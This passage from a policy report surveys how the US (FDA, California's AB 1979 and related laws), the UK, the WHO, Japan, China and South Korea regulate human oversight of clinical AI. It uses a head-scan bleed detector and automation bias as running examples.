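| Lists guideline treatments for end-stage kidney disease and shows how the patient matches them | Exempt | The doctor has time to check the basis |

On the FDA's reading, a sepsis alert like the Epic Sepsis Model is therefore a device, though the guidance is not binding.

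The legal definition of software that reorders a reading queue includes human review. A federal regulation describes radiological triage software as a tool that notifies clinicians of urgent images and does not remove any case from the queue. The tool works in parallel with ordinary care, which remains the default for every patient. A bleed detector cleared in this class is therefore intended for use where a radiologist still reads the scans it does not flag. Software that reported normal scans without a radiologist would fall outside the class and need its own authorisation, as autonomous retinopathy screening did.

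The FDA also considers human factors, meaning how a device's design affects the mistakes people make with it. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to identify tasks in which a user's mistake could cause serious harm, and to test the final design with at least 15 people from each group of users. In 2021 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators adopted the principle that developers should focus on how well the human and the AI perform together.

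A test with fifteen radiologists can reveal a confusing screen, but it is too small to measure automation bias well. If each radiologist read four scans with bleeds that the software had missed, and they found the bleed in 60% of all those readings, the true rate could be from about 48% to 72%. The range would be wider if some radiologists were much better than others. A manufacturer could therefore pass such a test without showing how well radiologists catch the software's misses.

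### Generative AI and the FDA

A whole report written by software is harder to review than a flag on an image. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the American market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, but some are coming. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two programs, one from Aidoc, that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. In 2026 both received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which can speed up development and review but does not allow a product to be sold.

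On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither draft nor final guidance. It suggests rating products on two scales. The first is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the second as how independently the software acts. This scale runs from giving information that does not direct the user, to giving information that does, to acting under supervision, to acting fully autonomously.

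Under this scheme, having a supervisor would presumably lower a product's risk rating. That makes sense only if the supervisor catches errors, so the FDA would need evidence that they do. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the FDA acknowledges in its paper that some users may be unable to recognise wrong outputs. The agency also asks whether telling patients to "talk to your doctor" makes software any less directive.

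The FDA also suggests testing such products somewhat as medical schools and hospitals test doctors. A product would first undergo benchmark tests and then a clinical check of whether it performs as intended, according to the press release the agency issued with the paper (FDA, 2026). The comparison could eventually favour autonomy, since a qualified doctor no longer needs someone to approve each decision. But a doctor's training covers far more than her final examinations test, so a similar result would show less about software than about a doctor.

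Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not explain which generative AI products are devices, or how much evidence each level of risk would require. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for close monitoring afterwards. Formal guidance may take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

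The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing healthcare providers argued that developers should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association (AMA) called for oversight based on risk, consistent with its existing policy that regulation should reflect both the harm and the benefit an AI system may bring. In November, the AMA also addressed malpractice. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the association will seek laws protecting physicians who decline to follow an AI's recommendation and wants vendors to be liable for defective products.

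### California's AB 1979

States license doctors and nurses, so they can regulate how a hospital uses software whether or not the software is a medical device. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1979, sponsored by the California Nurses Association, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and the offices of group practices.

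When an AI system informs a patient's care, these organisations must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment", according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters. They may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person. They also may not use it to direct unlicensed staff in performing such a function, although trainees can use AI in a supervised course.

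Hunton's *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots* quotes the definition, which covers systems that produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to help with decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the "timing of care". The last phrase matters for the head scan because it seems to cover software that only reorders the reading queue. If so, the hospital would have to ensure that a radiologist can move an unflagged scan forward, and a rule that makes a trainee wait for a consultant's permission to do so would be hard to defend.

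California's law probably forbids the most autonomous set-up, in which software issues reports of normal head scans on its own, although the AI Act appears to allow it. Reporting a head scan is a doctor's work, so a hospital using this set-up would be letting AI perform a licensed function independently. The ban applies however accurate the software is, and it does not appear to exempt software authorised by the FDA.

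AB 1979 was originally much stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026) analysed the March text, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) analysed the first April text, and the California Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026) analysed the second April text. The July wording, described in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), became law.

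| Version | Central rule |
|---|---|
| 19 March | No AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgment |
| 9 April | No AI for tasks that replace a licensed professional's judgment |
| 23 April | No clinical decision based solely on AI output, and a professional must exercise independent judgment when approving a decision based on it |
| 2 July | Reasonable steps so that professionals retain the ability to exercise independent judgment |

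The March version would have banned the bleed detector even as an aid, since reading a scan requires judgment. The last change is smaller but affects more hospitals. The second April version would have required the hospital to ensure that the radiologist exercised her judgment, while the law as passed only requires it to take reasonable steps to ensure that she can exercise it.

The weaker duty has some merit, because a hospital cannot guarantee what a radiologist is thinking when she signs a report, but it can give her enough time, access to the images and the authority to disagree. "Ability" covers most of the four conditions for meaningful oversight if read broadly, but requires little more than an edit button if read narrowly. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) described the bill as giving a doctor or nurse the final say, which is more than the wording guarantees.

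The narrower wording also led some opponents to drop their opposition. KALW reported in early September that hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed the bill because its definition of AI could cover tools that were already regulated and widely used. But the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association as neutral on the amended version. The state's main physicians' group, which had objected that earlier drafts would ban AI tools too broadly, also became neutral, according to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language report based on the Mercury News.

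The bill's supporters gave more than one reason for it. The California Nurses Association's *A.B. 1979* (2026), a fact sheet on the original bill, says that licensed professionals should continue to make patient care decisions, which fits both the dignity and the safety arguments. The union's president also told reporters that nurses feared hospitals were replacing them with AI. Protecting jobs is the "warm body" role in Crootof and colleagues' list. It may be a legitimate aim, but evidence about missed bleeds has no bearing on it.

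### What AB 1979 leaves open

The most practical uncertainty concerns batch approval of AI outputs. Suppose a clinic's AI prepares 60 prescription renewals and a doctor approves them all in five minutes, five seconds each on average. The clinic could argue that she prescribed the drugs and could have opened any request. A regulator could reply that the AI had effectively prescribed them independently, because nobody can judge 60 cases in that time. The regulator's reading fits the law's purpose better, but the wording does not clearly settle the question.

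It is also unclear which existing uses the law bans. World Journal reports that spokespeople for the bill's author and for the nurses' union could not name one. Autonomous retinopathy screening is an obvious test case. If deciding that a patient needs no referral is a licensed function, California clinics can't let the software do it alone, even though the FDA authorised it for that purpose. A clinic might argue that the software only produces a screening result, as a laboratory machine does. Another possible test case is a union's complaint in July that the healthcare company Kaiser used an algorithm, without a licensed clinician's supervision, to recommend a level of care to people seeking mental health services. Kaiser told the newspaper that its clinicians make the care decisions.

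Enforcement is also less direct than the duties suggest. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that a physician who violates the law comes under the jurisdiction of the state's medical boards. Licensing boards can seek an injunction or restraining order when a violation amounts to practising without a licence, and they keep their other powers. But the duty to take reasonable steps falls mainly on organisations. If a hospital allows its radiologists ten seconds per scan, disciplining a radiologist would punish the wrong party. An injunction against unlicensed practice probably would not apply either, because a licensed doctor signed the reports.

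A companion bill, AB 2575, would have addressed accountability more directly than AB 1979. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it would have protected health workers from employer retaliation based solely on their overriding or relying on an AI's output. It would also have barred anyone who developed, selected or deployed the system from arguing that they were no longer liable because a clinician had failed to override it, making it harder to use clinicians as liability sinks. Newsom vetoed the bill. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that he praised its aims and asked legislators to try again. He did sign SB 503, which requires developers and deployers of clinical decision support to reduce bias and document their efforts.

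An older California law, AB 3030 of 2024, ties an exemption to human review, much as the Cures Act does. A message that generative AI writes to a patient about their health must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human provider, unless a licensed provider has reviewed it (AGORA's *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)* summarises the exemption). This gives clinics a reason to have someone look at each message, but a patient may see no disclaimer even if a nurse only glanced at the message.

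### AI therapy in other states

State laws on AI in psychotherapy differ. A 2025 Illinois law requires therapy to come from a qualified professional. AI may not communicate with clients therapeutically or make therapeutic decisions on its own, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. Utah permits mental health chatbots as long as they disclose that they are AI, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*.

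The strongest argument for Illinois's approach is dignity, because the relationship with a therapist is a large part of the treatment. Utah's approach also respects autonomy by leaving the choice to the patient, but disclosure doesn't tell someone in crisis whether the advice is safe. California has not settled on either approach. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 903 as too broad. The bill would have banned therapy by chatbot and limited therapists' own use of AI. Opponents had complained that clinicians would constantly have to sign off on routine AI activity.

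### Insurers and the human who says no

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. The AI must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and cannot rely solely on data about groups. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, not the AI, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

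Similar federal rules have applied since 2024 to Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of the people on Medicare. A plan must consider the individual patient's circumstances, and an appropriate health professional must review a refusal on grounds of medical necessity. The agency that runs Medicare has said that a plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but may not end the care based on that prediction alone.

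These rules come closer to the dignity argument than anything the FDA enforces, since they give patients something like Susienka's judgment about their own case. They are also more specific than AB 1979 because they identify which decision needs a human. Software may usually approve a request by itself, but a person must make or review a refusal. This makes sense for insurance, where a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment. For a bleed detector, the dangerous output is "normal", so the same logic would require a radiologist to read the scans the software clears.

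Requiring a professional to sign a refusal gives the patient someone to name in an appeal, but it does not guarantee that the professional will consider the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process, but a doctor who signs a refusal in 1.2 seconds has not judged the case individually.

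### Civil-rights rules and accreditors

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly all hospitals. Since May 2025, a 2024 rule has required these programmes to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's extension of sex discrimination to gender identity, but left the duties on decision tools in place.

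This rule supports oversight by the institution, which Abulibdeh and colleagues also argue for. A hospital can comply only if someone there knows what inputs its tools use and compares their results across patients. However, the specific duty to look for inputs such as ethnicity may not apply to the detector that fails more often in elderly women from one ethnic minority, if that software receives only images. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but someone would first have to notice the difference in failure rates.

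Accreditors can influence more of a hospital's daily work. The Joint Commission accredits most American hospitals, and accreditation helps them qualify for Medicare payments. In September 2025, the Joint Commission published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up AI governance, test tools for risk and bias, monitor their quality, train staff and report safety events confidentially. These recommendations rest mainly on the safety argument and concern systemic oversight, which could catch a detector that performs worse after a hospital installs a new scanner.

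The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose its accreditation for ignoring it. If the Joint Commission made parts of it compulsory, those requirements could affect more hospitals than AB 1979 without new legislation.

### Federal pressure on state rules

The White House has opposed much state regulation of AI. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which promises a "minimally burdensome" national framework and directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal AB 1979 or SB 1120. Overriding them would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

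Developers might also argue that AB 1979 conflicts with the FDA's authorisation of autonomous devices, because federal law limits the extra requirements that states can place on devices. California would probably reply that it regulates clinics, not products, and that states have long decided who may practise medicine. That reply seems strong, though the hardest case for it would be a clinic forbidden to use a device for the only purpose the FDA had authorised. Meanwhile, some members of Congress have introduced bills to stop health plans from using AI to make clinical decisions without a clinician.

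## What the United Kingdom and other countries require

Britain has no general law on human oversight of clinical AI like the EU's AI Act. The duties that do apply come from older rules on medical devices, hospital software, radiation and personal data, and from the standards doctors must meet to keep their licence. A national commission has proposed rebuilding much of this system. The government has accepted the plan, but most of it is not yet law.

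### The rules in force in Britain

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply in England, Scotland and Wales, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law. The MHRA's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* explains that manufacturers must document how their product meets essential requirements for its intended use. These requirements cover bias and the risk that software will fail on patients unlike those it learned from, but they are less specific about oversight than Article 14.

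The product's class determines whether anyone outside the company checks this evidence. Manufacturers of Class I products, the lowest class, declare their own compliance. HTN reports that the Commission found many AI products are in this class, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of their risks and benefits. A bleed detector is more likely to have had an outside assessment, because many vendors also sell in the EU and Britain still accepts the EU's CE mark.

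In the UK, as in the United States, some software falls outside device regulation because a clinician is supposed to review its output. Recent MHRA guidance (also summarised by HTN) treats AI scribes this way if they only transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* reports that about 40% of British GPs use such scribes. If a summary leaves out a patient's blood thinner, the doctor who skims it may be the only safeguard.

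The closest British counterpart to Article 26 is a pair of NHS safety standards for health software in England, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for hospitals. Both the manufacturer and the hospital must keep a log of hazards, write a safety case explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable, and appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. For software that reorders the reading queue, the log might note that a bleed the software fails to flag could wait for hours, and the hospital might cap the wait. But a hospital could also write "a radiologist reviews every scan" beside every hazard. The standards do not require the hospital to measure how many of the software's errors radiologists catch, so the safety case could rest on a check that rarely works.

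Radiation law comes closer to requiring a human for each head scan. Under the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, employers must ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of every patient's exposure, including CT scans. The regulations give this task to people whom the employer has trained and authorised, not to software. A hospital that let a bleed detector report normal scans on its own could argue that the emergency doctor who reads the report has evaluated the scan, but that argument is weak if nobody has looked at the images.

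The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK GDPR's rule on automated decisions but kept most of the restrictions for health data. Under the Act, a significant decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". In the EU, this test comes from regulators' guidance.

The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, also says they remain responsible for the decisions they make when they use AI. Its *Good medical practice* requires them to work within their competence and to act when inadequate equipment or systems put patients at risk. A radiologist given ten seconds per scan therefore has a professional duty to object to the pace. This is fairer than expecting her to catch everything, but her managers decide whether to fix the problem.

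### Learner plates for software

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. It argues that the current rules suit unchanging products that a regulator can judge once. The MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, told the BBC that AI products "learn, they adapt, they drift", according to Eastern Eye. Many detectors do not learn after approval, but even a fixed one can get worse when the hospital changes its scanner.

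The Commission's best-known proposal is staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to British learner drivers' L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits. If it proved safe in real use, the MHRA would grant it a fuller authorisation. HTN adds that the early stages could involve extra risk controls and partnerships with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI.

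For software that clears normal head scans, the scheme might begin with a radiologist reading every scan the software would have cleared. Later she might read one in ten, and eventually only those of patients on blood thinners. The regulator would have to decide how much evidence justifies each step. If radiologists read 3,000 cleared scans and find no bleed, we can be 95% confident that the software misses a bleed in fewer than about one in 1,000 cleared scans. A hospital that does 10,000 head scans a year would need about four months to collect that many. The detector in the five-month test would fail quickly, because 3,000 of its cleared scans would contain roughly 45 bleeds.

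By the same arithmetic, a short first stage can prove little. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients in Utah's prescription pilot, the true rate could be above 1%.

A more serious problem is that the radiologists who supervise the software also produce the evidence of its safety. If they catch 40% of the bleeds it misses and the hospital counts only those, it will record ten misses for every 25 that occur. The more the radiologists trust the software, the fewer misses they will catch, so the software will seem safer and the regulator will relax the supervision sooner. To avoid this, some of the scans should go to experts who have not seen the software's output.

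Staged authorisation is also meant to be fast. The MHRA expects it to give British patients access to promising models before patients anywhere else, so some products would reach them with less evidence than usual. During that period the main protection is a supervising clinician, and the experiments on wrong advice give reason to doubt how well that protection works. The argument for the scheme is that laboratory tests miss problems that only appear in real hospitals, so someone has to use the software before anyone can know how safe it is. That seems right for software whose mistakes a radiologist can see on the image, but less convincing for a system whose advice takes as much work to check as to produce.

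### After approval

The Commission wants monitoring to continue for as long as a product is in use. Manufacturers would report performance more regularly, including any decline, and could be fined for breaking the rules. The Commission also wants to improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which staff and patients report problems with medicines and devices. According to Mondaq's summary of the Commission's call for evidence, many clinicians don't know the scheme already covers AI, so a radiologist who notices an AI tool repeatedly missing bleeds may tell only her colleagues.

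Hospitals would do much of this work. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, the charity that was the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale it needs. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, written by lawyers, also predicts a heavier burden on providers. The Commission's answer includes national guidance on readiness, staff training and a shared collection of what other hospitals have tried. This could help a small hospital write its safety case, but the hospital would still need a radiologist to read the audit sample.

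Software changes make monitoring particularly difficult. Under a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA already uses, the manufacturer sets out in advance which changes it may make and within what limits. It could then retrain its detector on images from a new scanner without applying for approval again. But a retrained detector may miss different bleeds, and radiologists who have learned the old version's weaknesses will look in the wrong places. A good plan would therefore include telling radiologists what has changed.

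The MHRA now plans to write guidance on human factors, like the FDA's. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports that the MHRA also proposes to consider a product's functions, design and context of use when judging what the product is for, which may matter more. This could make it harder for a vendor to sell software built for signing reports in seconds while claiming that it only assists a careful reader.

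The Commission also proposes that patients should be able to expect to know when AI is used in their care. This would go further than the AI Act, which does not require it for most medical devices. The Commission favours a proportionate approach, which is sensible because patients would soon stop reading notices if every piece of software had its own. However, a University of Edinburgh study described in Eastern Eye found that people could be less willing to disclose things such as drug use if they knew AI was processing the consultation. Such information can matter after a head injury. Secrecy would still be a poor solution, because a patient who doesn't know about the software cannot question its result.

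The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, but acceptance means different things for different proposals. The MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), Burges Salmon and Gowling WLG give the position as follows:

| Proposal | What the government has promised |
|---|---|
| Staged authorisation | To explore it |
| Change control plans | Draft guidance by December 2026 |
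| New rules on which software is a device, and in which class | Consultation by spring 2027, then secondary legislation |
| Human-factors guidance | Further details by spring 2027 |
| Telling patients about AI | A commitment to keep them informed |
| Public search tool for device incidents | A commitment to provide one |
| Stronger enforcement | The MHRA will explore additional powers |
| Timetable for all 44 recommendations | Roadmap by spring 2027 |

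The response did not immediately change the law. The MHRA has opened a new round of its AI Airlock, a programme that tests regulatory methods on real products, and this round will focus on monitoring after deployment. According to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026), a health bill would also allow ministers to create a licensing system in which the MHRA could assess devices itself rather than rely on outside bodies. Later regulations would set out the details.

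### What the public asked for

The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people through polls, focus groups, public meetings and its call for evidence. The most detailed discussions took place in March and April 2026, when the Health Foundation and the polling company Ipsos held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Their views led to five principles for regulating AI in health care. Participants gave accuracy top priority and considered human oversight a critical condition. They also wanted regulation to match the risk and did not want any group to receive worse care because of AI.

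Seventy-eight people cannot represent the country statistically, but they had time to think about a subject that most people rarely consider. The call for evidence, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026, is not representative either, because its respondents were individuals and organisations who chose to reply, many of them with a professional interest. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of them thought the current framework insufficient to ensure safety and performance. According to techUK, two-thirds of the industry respondents said that the framework restricts innovation, so respondents who consider the rules inadequate do not necessarily consider them too lax.

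A UK government summary of the engagement work reports that people were more comfortable with administrative uses of AI and much more cautious about AI that affects diagnosis, treatment or access to care. Trust also depended on whether people could understand and challenge AI-supported decisions. Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, said patients wanted AI to support clinicians rather than replace them, and wanted clear accountability if things went wrong. The foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) adds that patients and the public consistently stressed human connection.

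The public therefore seems to have understood "meaningful oversight" to mean several things. The wish for human connection resembles the dignity argument, and the wishes for accountability and accuracy resemble the other two arguments. A radiologist in another building who checks a scan may make the result more accurate, but she gives the patient no human connection. The patient gets that from an emergency doctor who explains the result and listens to their doubts, even if software read the scan.

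The top two principles can also conflict. If radiologists who review a very accurate detector's results add more errors than they remove, a hospital has to choose between accuracy and that form of oversight. Participants put accuracy first, which is some reason to think they would accept moving the human effort elsewhere, such as to audits and the conversation with the patient. But they also called oversight a critical condition, so regulators should ask the public about that case directly.

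### The World Health Organization

The World Health Organization's guidance is not binding, but governments with few regulators of their own may borrow from it. Its 2021 report *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* sets out six principles. The first is to protect human autonomy, which means that people should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. The WHO accepts that the form of oversight may depend on the risk, as long as the oversight is meaningful. It suggests that staff should be able to decide whether to use AI for a particular decision and to override the AI when they do use it.

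The WHO report also recommends that, where appropriate, software should rank several options instead of giving one. The FDA moved in the opposite direction in 2026, when it became more willing to exempt software that gives a single recommendation. The WHO's advice suits a choice between treatments better than a head scan, where the question is usually whether there is a bleed.

For accountability, the WHO proposes a "human warranty", under which patients and clinicians help evaluate a system during development and after hospitals start using it. People supervise the system at chosen points before and after the algorithm runs. A hospital could provide such a warranty without approving each output, so it is closer to meaningful human control than to case-by-case sign-off.

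In 2024 the WHO published guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in text and images and generate new content. The WHO warns about automation bias and recommends that governments require independent audits after such models are released on a large scale, with results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. These audits could show that a detector fails more often in one group of patients.

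### Japan, China and South Korea

In Japan, a physician must make the final decision when AI supports diagnosis or treatment. Article 17 of the Medical Practitioners' Act reserves medical practice for physicians, and a December 2018 health ministry notice explains how this applies to AI. The notice treats such software as a tool that supplies information and makes the physician responsible for the final decision. A radiologist can freely use a bleed detector on these terms, but a detector that reported normal scans without a physician would have no clear legal basis.

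This rule is clear, and a patient always knows who was responsible. But it makes the physician responsible even if she lacked the time or information to disagree, so it risks creating liability sinks. The software must also meet Japan's requirements for medical devices.

China's most distinctive requirements come from its 2022 trial rules on online diagnosis and treatment, which forbid AI software to impersonate a doctor or provide care in a doctor's place. Doctors must verify their identity before they see patients online and must issue prescriptions themselves, and AI may not generate prescriptions automatically. An online service that worked like the later phases of Utah's pilot would therefore be illegal in China, however well it performed.

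Inspectors can enforce a ban like this more easily than a duty to stay aware of automation bias, because it is easier to check who logged in and who issued a prescription than whether the doctor thought about the bias. The rules cover online care, so they do not govern how a hospital may use a bleed detector. Chinese device law matters more for that use. It puts decision-support software in the highest risk class if its algorithm does not yet have an established record in medicine.

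South Korea places its duties mainly on companies. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, counts medical devices among the uses of "high-impact" AI. Businesses that develop such AI, or offer products and services based on it, must have a plan for managing risks and explain the system's results as far as technically feasible. They must also ensure that people manage and supervise the system, and keep documents that show what they have done. A hospital that only uses a purchased detector is probably a user under the Act and would not have these duties.

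The Act therefore resembles the EU's rules for vendors but has no equivalent of its rules for hospitals. Europe might have roughly the same arrangement if lawmakers moved medical devices out of the EU AI Act's main requirements. The Act's penalties are also much smaller than the EU's, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about US$20,000). The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines.

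The table compares these rules with those of the EU and the United States:

| Place | Who bears the main duty | Must a person review each case? | What proof is required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Vendor and hospital, from August 2028 for devices | No general rule | Technical documents, outside assessment and logs |
| United States | Manufacturer under federal law, care providers under California's | No general federal rule; California bars AI from performing licensed functions alone from 2027 | FDA authorisation for most higher-risk devices, none for exempt software |
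| Great Britain | Manufacturer, hospital and doctor | Probably for CT scans, under radiation law; otherwise no general rule | Device evidence and, in England, hazard logs and safety cases |
| Japan | Doctor | Yes, the doctor makes the final judgment | Device approval or certification, depending on risk |
| China | Doctor and online provider | Yes, for online diagnosis and prescriptions | Device registration and verified identity of the doctor |
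| South Korea | Companies that develop or offer the AI | No, but people must supervise the system | Records of risk management and supervision |
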